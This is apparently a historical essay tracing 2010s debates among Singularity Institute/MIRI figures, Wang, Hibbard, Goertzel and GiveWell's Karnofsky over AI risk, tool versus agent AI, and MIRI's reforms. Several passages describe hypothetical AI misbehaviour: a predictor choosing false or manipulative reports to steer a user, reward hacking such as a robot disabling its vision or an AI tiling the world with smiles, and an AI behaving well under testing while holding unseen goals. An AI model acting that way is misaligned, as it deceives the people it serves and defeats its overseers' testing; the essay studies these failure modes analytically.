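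Wang expected an intelligent system to derive new goals from its experience. These might conflict with each other and would not have to follow logically from the goals its designers had given it. He thought designers could fully control the goals only by controlling everything the system experienced, which was impossible in practice. In his view, making an AI friendly was therefore mostly a matter of education, and nobody could design a safe AI any more than parents could ensure that their baby would never become a criminal. Even fixed goals would not guarantee safety, because a system with good goals could still do damage through ignorance. A system with fixed goals, knowledge and resources would be safe, but it would be an ordinary computer.

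Muehlhauser answered by separating instrumental goals, which are means to an end, from final goals. He agreed that experience would change an agent's instrumental goals, but cited Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal was to finish *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, people could be fairly confident that it would do so, even if they couldn't predict each move.

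Wang never responded to the distinction, and the exchange ended there. Bostrom's argument applies to an agent that already judges its options by a settled set of final goals. Wang doubted that an adaptive system would be that kind of agent, and a system that cannot keep its goals stable has little use for a reason to preserve them. They were disagreeing about engineering, and in 2012 there was no AGI to examine.

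The other dispute was over whether anyone could study safety before knowing what AGI would look like. Wang thought not, because educating an AGI would require a theory of how it learned, and researchers would get most of that theory from working with "baby AGIs", much as parents learn from their children. Muehlhauser replied that many problems did not depend on the design. For example, nobody could tell an AGI to do what humans want without knowing what that is, and philosophers and computer scientists could start on that question right away. He also asked whether Wang's support for more research included research on making bird flu deadlier. Wang answered that nobody yet had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down.

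Wang's reasons for doubting the Institute's remedy also made the danger look worse. He himself said that education could not guarantee safety. One reader observed that people are bad at raising children, and that if raising an AGI was similar but less predictable, it seemed a terrible thing to attempt.

On 20 April, less than two weeks after the dialogue began, Wang wrote that both participants had made their beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would be a poor use of time. He expected any consensus to come from further research.

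### Who persuaded the readers

Muehlhauser should have had the advantage on Less Wrong, where the discussion took place, but one reader who claimed no expertise found Wang "way more convincing". Wang's points were easy to follow, while Muehlhauser's depended on unfamiliar terms and on papers that Wang did not respect. A second reader had the same first reaction but attributed it to Wang's status as a professor and his simple language, and thought less of Wang's arguments after rereading them.

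Several people blamed the presentation. Muehlhauser had linked ordinary phrases such as "wrong question" to Less Wrong posts, which one reader called "alienating and potentially condescending" in a letter to a professor. Muehlhauser wished Wang had read the articles because he thought they explained why Wang's position was misguided. Another reader told him to name a couple of essential articles at the start, because someone who gets five links in an email will probably ignore them all. A commenter from the Institute was dismayed by Wang's low opinion of its work and concluded it would have to communicate better to win over AGI researchers. Someone else suggested approaching graduate students, who would have less to lose by deciding that AI research was dangerous.

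At least one reader took a useful technical point from Wang, that even a Friendly AI might need tests on small models before anyone switched on the full version. Another reader said the dialogues were worthwhile because reading them had lowered their respect for mainstream AI researchers. If that reaction was common, the series may have made part of its audience less willing to listen to the people Muehlhauser was trying to reach.

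### Hibbard and the politics of AI

Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the closest of the three to the Institute. He was already working on the technical side of AI safety. But in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he said he was more worried about an AI that understood the values of its rich and powerful owners perfectly well and dominated everyone else on their behalf. He wanted a political movement to make AI benefit everyone, and thought it was impossible to slow the technology down.

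Hibbard argued that a machine smart enough to threaten humanity would be smart enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but said that being able to learn them would not make the machine care about them. He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn and serve human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

Hibbard then made a narrower claim. He argued that every reasonable person thinks human extinction is about the worst thing possible, so a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) built from human preferences should give extinction the lowest score, even if it got much else wrong. Muehlhauser objected that people consider some fates worse than death, that many think extinction without much suffering would be better than the present, and that a machine that interprets terms literally would still need a definition of "human".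 In reply, Hibbard changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" and withdrew his claim that the result would hold over a "broad" range of methods. Muehlhauser apologized for overstating the original claim.

These small corrections made Hibbard's claim easier to test, but the main difference remained. Hibbard said he had no proof of a solution to the technical problem and that their different levels of worry came from different intuitions. When they finished in July, he was still more concerned about AI that served a narrow group. Muehlhauser said he was just as worried about well-meaning builders who did not take unintended consequences seriously.

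### Goertzel's later views

Goertzel wrote his 2025 article in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also worked at MIRI. He placed his time at the Institute several years too early, but said his old essay had "largely the same upshot" as the new one. He still accepted that nobody could rule out extinction, and still thought it irrational to conclude from this that extinction was nearly certain. He was also still skeptical of proofs of safety, and in May 2024 had published a post called "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept".

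Goertzel did have new evidence to discuss. Developers can influence how large language models behave by training them, and he took this as a hint that AI can learn values. He also thought the models showed that intelligence and values are linked. The first point is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the second, because if training can push a model's values in different directions, its intelligence does not determine what they will be.

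In the 2026 debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira drew out how Goertzel's views compared with the premises of 2010. Goertzel had moved toward the third premise. In 2010 he had not known how to estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, but he now expected human-level AGI in about 2029 and a massive increase in its ability six to twelve months later. The only reason he gave for the increase taking longer than a week was that the AGI might be cautious about altering itself.

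On the fourth premise, Goertzel was still an optimist. He had worked out a mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right design would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself, but he admitted that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty one would become kind. His position therefore makes the starting values very important, and it relies on good goals lasting, which Wang had doubted any designer could ensure. Goertzel did not think good starting values would be hard to provide. He compared the task to raising children and said that his three grown-up ones had turned out pretty nice. He worried instead that the first builders might care more about their own wealth and power, a fear much like Hibbard's.

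When Shapira asked Goertzel for his probability of doom, Goertzel said there was no rational way to estimate it and offered π percent. Shapira then asked whether he would turn an imaginary dial that would halve the time to every AI breakthrough. Goertzel said he would, because it would speed up his own group along with everyone else, and he thought his group would get there first.

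## How did the Singularity Institute answer GiveWell's 2012 critique?

Unlike Hanson and the AGI researchers, Holden Karnofsky could help the Singularity Institute raise money, because donors relied on GiveWell's advice. Some of them kept asking about the Institute. In June 2010, Karnofsky told readers of the GiveWell blog that he did not consider it a strong place to give and that he would explain more thoroughly later, which took him almost two years. Before publishing that explanation, he tried out his main idea on Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom Open Philanthropy later described as a major donor to the Institute.

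### Karnofsky's conversation with Tallinn

Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone on 10 May 2011, exchanged emails until 24 June, and published the whole conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. Karnofsky thought that working on AGI safety in 2011 was like designing Facebook before the internet.

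Karnofsky then asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions couldn't simply report them. He said computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight because people understood arithmetic well enough to program it, not because the computers rewrote their own code. He argued that people could program prediction too if they came to understand it equally well.

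Tallinn admitted that he had never considered this. By the next day he had answered that such a program would be unstable even if it never tried to improve itself. Somebody would only have to connect it to a simple "master" program that queried it for the best action and then took that action. His example was a master program that repeatedly queried it for the data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

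Karnofsky compared his program to Google Maps, which doesn't drive anybody's car unless the owner finds a way to connect the two. He called this "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He also wrote out roughly how the program would work:

1. Turn the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Take each possible action in turn, predict its outcome from a fixed set of data, and score the outcome.
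3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action to the user, with its predicted consequences.

Karnofsky asked Tallinn which part was dangerous. Tallinn chose the prediction in the second step. He argued that anything able to predict the world that well would already have to be an AGI, so Karnofsky might just have moved all the usual problems into one function. Karnofsky replied that people can predict the results of an action without taking it, and he saw no reason why a computer couldn't.

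Tallinn also asked whether it would be trivial to add a "main loop" that used the predictor repeatedly to pursue a goal. Karnofsky said it probably would, but he was more worried that a person would use the machine to take over the world. He also saw little use for the Institute's research. He argued that a well-meaning owner who accepted oversight from other people would be safe without the research, and that a greedy owner would not trust it.

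By the end, Tallinn summarized Karnofsky as being at least 99% sure that the first AGI would be a planner of this kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky said the summary was not exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought it even more likely that narrower AI programs would make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

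He also suspected that they disagreed mainly about philosophy and how people would use AI, and much less about computer science. This seems right, and it helps explain why the Institute's official answer on tool AI, which was mostly about computer science, did not persuade him.

### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that he hoped someone would change his mind, the Institute would accept his objections and improve, or its supporters would give their money elsewhere. He made three objections to the Institute's case.

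Karnofsky's first objection was that even a "Friendly" AGI would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute had built one and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the formal argument for its safety. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, who compared the problem to cryptography, where researchers with decades of practice still discover that a security proof was wrong or used the wrong definition of security. An AGI's builders might also choose bad values, or give it a false picture of the world that nobody noticed until the AGI had already changed a great deal. Karnofsky believed that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results, and this plan allowed no test.

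Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute ignored the difference between tools and agents. In his scheme, both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data available. A tool then explains the calculation to its user, while an agent carries out the action. He classed software like Google Maps as a tool. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and a user who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

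Programmers can usually keep these two steps separate, so Karnofsky expected them to be able to run an AGI as a tool. He thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". Neither step instructs the program to achieve a goal in the world, so he saw no reason for it to deceive anyone. The Institute had written about "Oracle AI", which answers questions, but he thought the Institute always pictured a machine with its own goals, either locked in a box or designed to want to be helpful. His tool would have no goals. It could also help people study how to make a safe agent and let them experiment first, which he found missing from the Institute's plan.

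He had already heard the reply that a tool would have to collect data, which might be dangerous. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Another reply was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He thought that anyone reckless enough to do so was unlikely to slow down to use the Institute's theory, so the remedy was security against such people.

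Karnofsky was bothered that the Institute had published almost nothing on the question. Supporters had often referred him to Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper to explain why an AGI would have certain drives, but Omohundro had defined an AI as a system with goals, which was the premise Karnofsky wanted someone to defend.

His third objection was that the Institute's scenario was too specific. Narrower AI programs might change the world so much that no theory from 2012 would still apply, or friendliness might come with competence. For example, as far as he knew, programmers could judge Siri's intelligence only by how helpful it was. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

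Karnofsky said he would have found the Institute's case strong if the only objections had been some more familiar ones, such as doubts that AGI was coming soon or would attack people. This put him much closer to the Institute than most AI researchers were. But he concluded that the Institute's work, if it affected the risk of extinction at all, would increase that risk by encouraging people to build agents.

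Karnofsky also repeated his 2011 complaints about the staff's lack of achievements and endorsements. On the phone, Tallinn had relayed one endorsement from Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google and had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Karnofsky saw no evidence that the Institute's people were unusually rational, though they seemed to believe they were. He had enjoyed the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, but said that enjoyable essays about basketball would not show that their author could play. The staff seemed to him to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He also cited the 2009 theft of $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of its budget for that year.

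Some supporters had told GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. He rejected this argument and pointed out that Yudkowsky did too. He advised people who cared about existential risk to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later, and wait for a better giving opportunity.

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell could not promise to read every comment, but he promised to read up to 50,000 words authorized by the Institute's director or a majority of its board. The Institute had reason to word its answer carefully, since a poor one might lower his opinion of it. The offer also addressed his complaint about vagueness, because the Institute would have to stand behind anything it sent him.

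### Yudkowsky on tool AI

Yudkowsky replied in June and discussed little besides tool AI. He argued first that building a planning program would take the same experts as building an agent. Someone would still have to give it a model of the world, make sure the model included the user, and work out what the user wanted. If its builders never let the program modify itself, they could skip some of the mathematics, but he would still recruit mostly the same kind of team.

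Yudkowsky then went through Karnofsky's program and found four parts that nobody knew how to write: understanding the user, predicting the world, searching for plans, and explaining the result. Karnofsky's sketch had the search try every possible action, which it could not do. Even Google Maps doesn't try every route. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Proving that some positions need at least 20 moves took 15 years, and finding a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer took another 15. People managed this by inventing new algorithms, and a planner that was better than people at hard problems would have to invent algorithms too, which is very different from looking up a route.

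A program's advice was also hard to explain. A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of possible positions. If a planning program predicts that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even whether the protein folds as predicted. The obvious remedy is to have the program give explanations that people can understand.

A LessWrong commenter had given a good example of what could go wrong next, even if the program only puts words on a screen. A sick man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The programmers have designed the program to choose a report whose predictions are accurate. It reports that he will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that this is 99.999% certain. He believes the report and kills himself, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost. Suppose the programmers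 instead design the program to choose whatever report leads to the best outcome for him. It would then choose a false report whenever that would work better. If they measure the outcome by how happy he is, the report may persuade him to take drugs.

The example works against a program that chooses its words for their effect on the reader, but Karnofsky's tool was supposed to choose a plan and print what it expected to happen. In this case the printout would include the man's suicide, and he would presumably reject the plan. But if a plan has millions of steps, nobody can read them all, and Karnofsky had not said how the ones to print would be chosen. Yudkowsky therefore showed that a safe tool would need careful design, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent.

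Yudkowsky's third argument was that the Institute could hardly be negligent for failing to discuss tool AI when so few people had thought of it. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and Goertzel and Hibbard each had a different solution that they considered obvious. Russell and Norvig's textbook discussed AI risk and Friendly AI for three and a half pages without proposing tool AI. Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions, arguing that people notice the programs that communicate with them and forget the rest. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mixture without a person's approval, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds.

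The point about software was good and directly contradicted Karnofsky's reason for calling tools the default. The excuse was weaker, because Karnofsky was complaining both that the Institute had overlooked a proposal and that its own argument assumed an AGI would be an agent. An organization should be able to defend its own assumptions. One of the Institute's main donors had also known about the idea for a year by June 2012.

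Yudkowsky spent less time on the claim that a carefully checked Friendly AI would still probably end in disaster. He said he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety, and most of the work lay in proving the right thing. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all the intelligent people checking the design would miss something. He said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong. But there was a penalty, and Karnofsky's objection was that humanity would have no chance to correct a wrong guess.

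In the comments, Karnofsky suggested a way to turn AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, into a tool. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by combining the predictions of a huge set of programs. He said nobody would know what the parts of those programs represented or be able to ask AIXI to display the consequences of a plan. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, but people still understand what it shows them.

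Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to be a guide. He pointed to the program that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix, which blended 107 algorithms and whose reasoning would be much harder to examine. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways to examine it, and asked for real cases in which people had needed to prove that software was safe before running it. Another reader suggested cryptography and the space shuttle. They did not settle the matter, but they found a question that evidence could answer, namely how well people can follow the reasoning of a complicated program.

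### Muehlhauser's reply and Karnofsky's answer

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, answered the rest of the critique in July. He agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague, and said that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements and that its leaders had often been "pretty irrational" about running an organization. He also agreed that the staff had spent more time building a movement than doing research, but said that until recently the Institute had too little money and too few suitable people to do anything else. He rejected the suggestion that it sell a commercial product because he thought this would be a distraction. He was already changing how the Institute worked.

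Muehlhauser and Karnofsky misunderstood each other on the first objection, which Muehlhauser thought depended on the second. He argued that if tools were no safer than agents, the first objection claimed only that research on Friendly AI could reduce the risk but not remove it, which the Institute had always said. Karnofsky answered that some other approach might still be safer, perhaps one nobody had thought of yet. Muehlhauser repeated his claim and said they seemed to be talking past each other. Karnofsky's argument was stronger, because his doubt about launching an untested AGI doesn't depend on whether tool AI works, and neither reply explained how the Institute would test an AGI.

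Muehlhauser did better on the third objection. Many people thought that the Institute's case required a sudden takeoff, and he admitted that its own name and writings encouraged this. He offered a version that did not:

1. Machines will eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them so easily.
2. They won't necessarily do things that people like.
3. Research can improve the odds that they will.
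4. The research should start now, because it may take a long time and AI companies have weak incentives to do it.

This was an improvement, because someone who agreed with Hanson about the pace of AI could accept all four points. One reader had always been bothered by the apparent reliance on a sudden takeoff and was glad it was dropped. But the new version made a much weaker case for the Institute in particular, because many kinds of research might improve the odds, and other people might be better at doing it.

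Muehlhauser had similar trouble answering Karnofsky's worry that the research would become obsolete. He said that a Friendly AI team would not commit to one approach, because part of its job was to work out which research would stay relevant. A reader found this "unsettling" and thought it sounded like a way to avoid specifics. Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky would soon publish a series on the open problems, and that pretending to know the right approach so early would be worse.

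The Institute used only 13,940 of the 50,000 words that Karnofsky's offer allowed. Muehlhauser authorized three pieces: his own reply, Yudkowsky's reply, and a long comment about recent improvements. One reader showed the July reply to a chat channel full of skeptics, where somebody said there didn't seem to be much in it. Another reader compared Karnofsky's post to an intriguing short story and Muehlhauser's to a dry paper that kept referring people elsewhere for the details.

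Karnofsky thanked both men but still did not recommend the Institute. He accepted that some of his criticisms had less force if its mission was to reduce AI risk in any way that might work. But a donor can judge a narrow project by whether it delivers what it promised. Karnofsky said that a mission this broad requires a donor to trust the people, so he would need stronger evidence that they were exceptional. Muehlhauser had pointed to the Sequences, the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which had attracted mathematicians and computer scientists. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough evidence.

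Muehlhauser compared the Institute with the few other groups that worked on AI risk, while Karnofsky compared it with every charity that wanted money. Karnofsky did not accept that reducing existential risk should dominate all other aims, so he gave little weight to the Institute being the best choice in a tiny field. Wei Dai asked him what sort of organization would meet his standard, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if the Institute's donors put their money in funds instead. Muehlhauser said he wanted to hear the answer too. If no such organization was likely to appear, waiting for it would have a downside that Karnofsky had not taken into account.

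Karnofsky still thought the Institute was promoting a more dangerous approach than tool AI. Neither side had persuaded the other on this point, though both positions were clearer than in May.

### What happened when people built the tools

For years nobody had a general-purpose AI to test the argument on. Then companies trained large language models, which at first mostly answered questions and left people to decide what to do. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, West (2023) asked which side had been right in a post titled *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than the supporters of tool AI expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, thought developers were heading straight for the agents the Institute had feared.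 He said he would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take a long series of actions on their own.

He did not need the five years. Many people now run language models as agents that write software, use other programs and work through long tasks without approval for each step. Addison's description was reasonable when he wrote it but is now out of date.

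In hindsight, the weakest part of Karnofsky's case was his claim that connecting a tool to the world would be neither easy nor tempting. According to *AGI isn't just a technology*, someone took only a few weeks in June 2020 to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. Many agents are close to what Tallinn described in 2011. A short program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out, gives the model the result, and repeats. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had also answered Karnofsky, had predicted that people would want agents because they would be more useful and valuable than tools.

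Karnofsky had also divided future developers into careful ones who would keep their AI as a tool and reckless ones who would ignore safety research. The companies that build agents fit neither description, because they let their models act but also train them to refuse dangerous requests. The Institute was therefore right that safety research could matter to people who were going to build agents anyway.

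However, Karnofsky was right about some important things. The first widely useful general AI answered questions, and nobody had to give it a mathematical description of human values first. His remark about Siri has also held up. Developers train language models partly on whether people find the answers helpful, so being useful and doing what the user wants have turned out to overlap a good deal.

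GPT-4's behavior is awkward for the Institute's side. Nate Soares of MIRI used to cite the enchanted broom from *Fantasia* to illustrate the problem of machines taking instructions too literally. The broom is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because adding water always makes it slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of West's post pointed out that if this story were basically right, GPT-4 should constantly make silly mistakes of the same kind. It mostly used common sense instead. Another commenter said this was because the model had learned from human writing what people mean by such requests.

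The same evidence weakens Yudkowsky's claim that understanding the user would be one of the great unsolved parts of a planner, but it doesn't show that a more capable model would care what the user wants. The first commenter also accepted that the worries about deception and power-seeking remained.

Yudkowsky's view has held up better than Karnofsky's on whether people can follow the machine's reasoning. Karnofsky imagined a program that would list possible actions, score each one and show clearly how it got the scores. A language model contains no such list for a programmer to display. People can read the explanation it writes, but they understand only part of the computation behind it, so they can't assume the explanation is complete or true.

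Keeping an AI as a tool may also help less than Karnofsky hoped. Branwen argued that people check a tool's answers less carefully as they come to trust it, and that a summary can leave out a plan's most important drawback. Another commenter under West's post thought the distinction between tools and agents hardly mattered for safety, because if an AI can produce plans that reliably change the world, the plans themselves are dangerous, and people who trust them will carry them out. Karnofsky had accepted part of this in 2011, when he called his own Google Maps AGI "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever they wanted.

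Karnofsky's point about testing has held up better than his point about tools. Developers have released weaker systems, watched them go wrong and adjusted them, rather than writing down a theory of human values, checking it and switching on an all-powerful machine. This is the kind of feedback he wanted, but developers have got it from agents too, so the benefit he claimed for tools was not unique to them. It also works only while failures are small enough to recover from, and the Institute had always feared a later system whose failure would not be. By September 2016, before the rise of language models, Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of the wider risk, as *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained.

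## Why did GiveWell's co-founder change his mind, and what had the Institute changed?

Four years after Holden Karnofsky declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, the grantmaker he led was funding it. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The dates don't fit very well with the idea that the Institute won him over by reforming in response to his critique, and Karnofsky himself gave a different explanation.

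### Reforms that began before the critique

In the first comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Luke Muehlhauser listed eighteen improvements at the Institute. He counted from September 2011, when he and a new director of development, Louie Helm, joined the staff. That was eight months before Karnofsky published. These are some of the changes:

| Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
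|---|---|
| No strategic plan | A plan with input from all the staff and the board's approval |
| Very little news of what the Institute was doing | Monthly progress reports |
| Very few peer-reviewed papers | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |
| Staff ignored the accountant's recommendations | Staff were working with the accountant and looking for a good bookkeeper |
| A thief took about $118,000 before anyone noticed | Three or four people regularly checked the accounts |

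Karnofsky dated the theft to 2009, and Muehlhauser to 2010. By May 2012 the Institute had won court judgments for much of the money and was pursuing the rest.

Muehlhauser said the list showed only that the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function". Some of the improvements dated back to 2010, when Amy Willey, who had joined in December 2009, started monthly board meetings in February and monthly financial reports in December.

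The comments turned into an argument about why the changes had taken eleven years. Yudkowsky said they could not have happened without more money. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that many had cost almost nothing and several came from a *For Dummies* guide to running nonprofits. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he couldn't run the organization himself, and that the money had kept it going until it found someone who could. He had read a similar guide when he founded the Institute in 2000. Another commenter, who knew the earlier years from the inside, remembered staff working for between 400 and 1,800 hours on several attempts at a strategic plan without finishing any.

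The critique can't have caused reforms that came before it. Karnofsky may have had some earlier influence, because in February 2011 he had complained to the staff about their lack of achievements, but Muehlhauser didn't credit him with any. Muehlhauser attributed the reforms to reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved the same problem, and doing what they said. After reading a draft of the critique, he conceded to Karnofsky that its complaints were either correct or not yet answered by the Institute in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this significantly in the Institute's favor.

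### Why the Institute turned to mathematics

The larger changes came after the critique. In mid-2012 the Institute began negotiating with Singularity University, which had offered to take over the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the Institute provisionally decided to cut back its outreach at that time. The deal closed in December, and as part of it the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. It chose the new name after some market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name (MIRI, 2013).

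The offer for the Summit explains the timing well enough without Karnofsky's influence, though the Institute was answering him during the same months.

In April 2013, MIRI announced that it had narrowed its work from three activities to one, research (MIRI 2013). The new Center for Applied Rationality had taken over its rationality training. MIRI would put less effort into outreach and most of its research effort into the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had consulted more than twenty outside advisers, and its published reasons did not include GiveWell's critique. MIRI said that the Oxford and Cambridge centers could do outreach with a prestige it lacked, and that very few people could do good research on strategy, whereas a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft of one result within hours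 of MIRI posting it.

The mathematics concerned how an AI that rewrites itself could trust its own reasoning. One obstacle was the logician Alfred Tarski's 1936 proof that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Four people met for MIRI's first research workshop in November 2012 and found what MIRI called a "loophole", a logic that works with the probabilities of sentences instead. MIRI produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all previous years combined, by the count in the research part of its *2013 in Review*. *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* continued in the same direction.

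This addressed one of Karnofsky's complaints, that the staff spent most of their time on things other than their stated goal. But it also committed MIRI more deeply to research that he thought would probably turn out to be irrelevant, so it seems unlikely that Muehlhauser did it to satisfy GiveWell.

### The meeting in October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky and two people who shared his doubts met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky. Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, had read a draft of the 2012 critique. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science there. Karnofsky said he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy, but he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

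In the transcript, which MIRI (2014) edited before publication, Muehlhauser explained the turn to technical work. He thought nobody else would do it, and he expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build safe systems. He also said technical problems attracted more brilliant people and got more attention from academics. He didn't mention the critique in this answer, though its author had asked the question.

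Yudkowsky had little hope that bringing safety results to a future AGI project at the last minute would work. He thought its builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. Steinhardt saw this as more a matter of degree. He thought that the more technical safety research people did, the later in development they could add safety. He also doubted that mathematicians were the best people to recruit.

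Much of the argument was about how much testing can show, for example when an AI has behaved well 10,000 times in a row. Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust, and that methods based on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only for cases like those already tested. He argued that a superintelligent AI would have options that no earlier version had, so its past good behavior would be a poor guide. He gave the example of an AI that makes people happy and can do so only by making them smile. It does well until it can manufacture smiling faces directly, and then it covers everything with them.

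Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei thought its understanding of the world was too brittle for it to have got that far. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and a smile perfectly well. Its programmers had misunderstood the AI, because they had seen only its behavior and didn't know its goal. He added that an AI with a false belief, such as that things fall upward, will soon run into trouble and have reason to correct it, but if a tenth of its goals are wrong, nothing in the world will show it the error, even if the other nine-tenths are right.

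Amodei then suggested that safety and competence might go together, in which case many AIs capable of ending the world would break down before they could do it. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but he saw no reason why the reverse should be true. Neither had a way to measure how often safety and competence would coincide.

Steinhardt expected people to have strong incentives to teach AI systems what they want, well before anyone built a superhuman one. Researchers were already writing programs that watched an expert drive and inferred the driver's goals. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that there would still be no one in thirty years. Steinhardt was closer to the truth. AI companies now train their models on people's judgments of the models' answers, although Yudkowsky could fairly object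 that this is much cruder than what he meant. Steinhardt was also right about logic, since the most capable systems today learn statistically from huge amounts of data.

The participants could not agree on a neutral summary. Steinhardt drafted one, Yudkowsky thought it expressed his views badly, and MIRI (2014) published the two sides' wording side by side. Two of the disagreements were about getting help from other people. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get others to do something useful about safety, but Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Steinhardt and Amodei said a description in ordinary English was enough for academics, who know how to make a problem precise once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before it could hand it to anyone else.

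### What Amodei and Steinhardt did next

Steinhardt spoke to Muehlhauser again on 21 January 2014, in a conversation that MIRI (2014) summarized. Steinhardt thought that MIRI had trouble engaging other researchers mainly because of differences in culture and communication, and that the number of steps in its argument might matter less. He would start with the harm that badly engineered systems do, point out that people were relying on autonomous systems more and more, and conclude that somebody had to work out how to avoid unacceptable errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said that some people weren't excited about the framing.

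In June 2016 Steinhardt and Amodei, by then at Google, made much the same case with four other researchers. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend. It described five research problems, largely in plain English, and many machine learning researchers took them up. Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated how much a good description of the problems could help attract researchers to them.

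One of the five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot might disable its vision so that it no longer sees any mess. This is a smaller-scale version of the smiling faces example, a kind of failure that both men had found implausible in 2013. The idea need not have come from Yudkowsky, because machine learning researchers had their own examples.

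Amodei later led research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, where he is chief executive. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and continued to work on making machine learning systems reliable. MIRI did not persuade either of them to adopt its approach, but both made AI safety a large part of their careers. The meeting probably had little influence on that, since they were already interested enough in 2013 to spend hours arguing about it.

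### What Karnofsky still doubted in January 2014

Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky again on 16 January 2014. According to his summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), confusion over the term "existential risk" took up much of the first nine pages of the transcript. He had thought it meant events that would kill everyone more or less at once, while the other two used a wider meaning that also covered outcomes such as never settling other planets.

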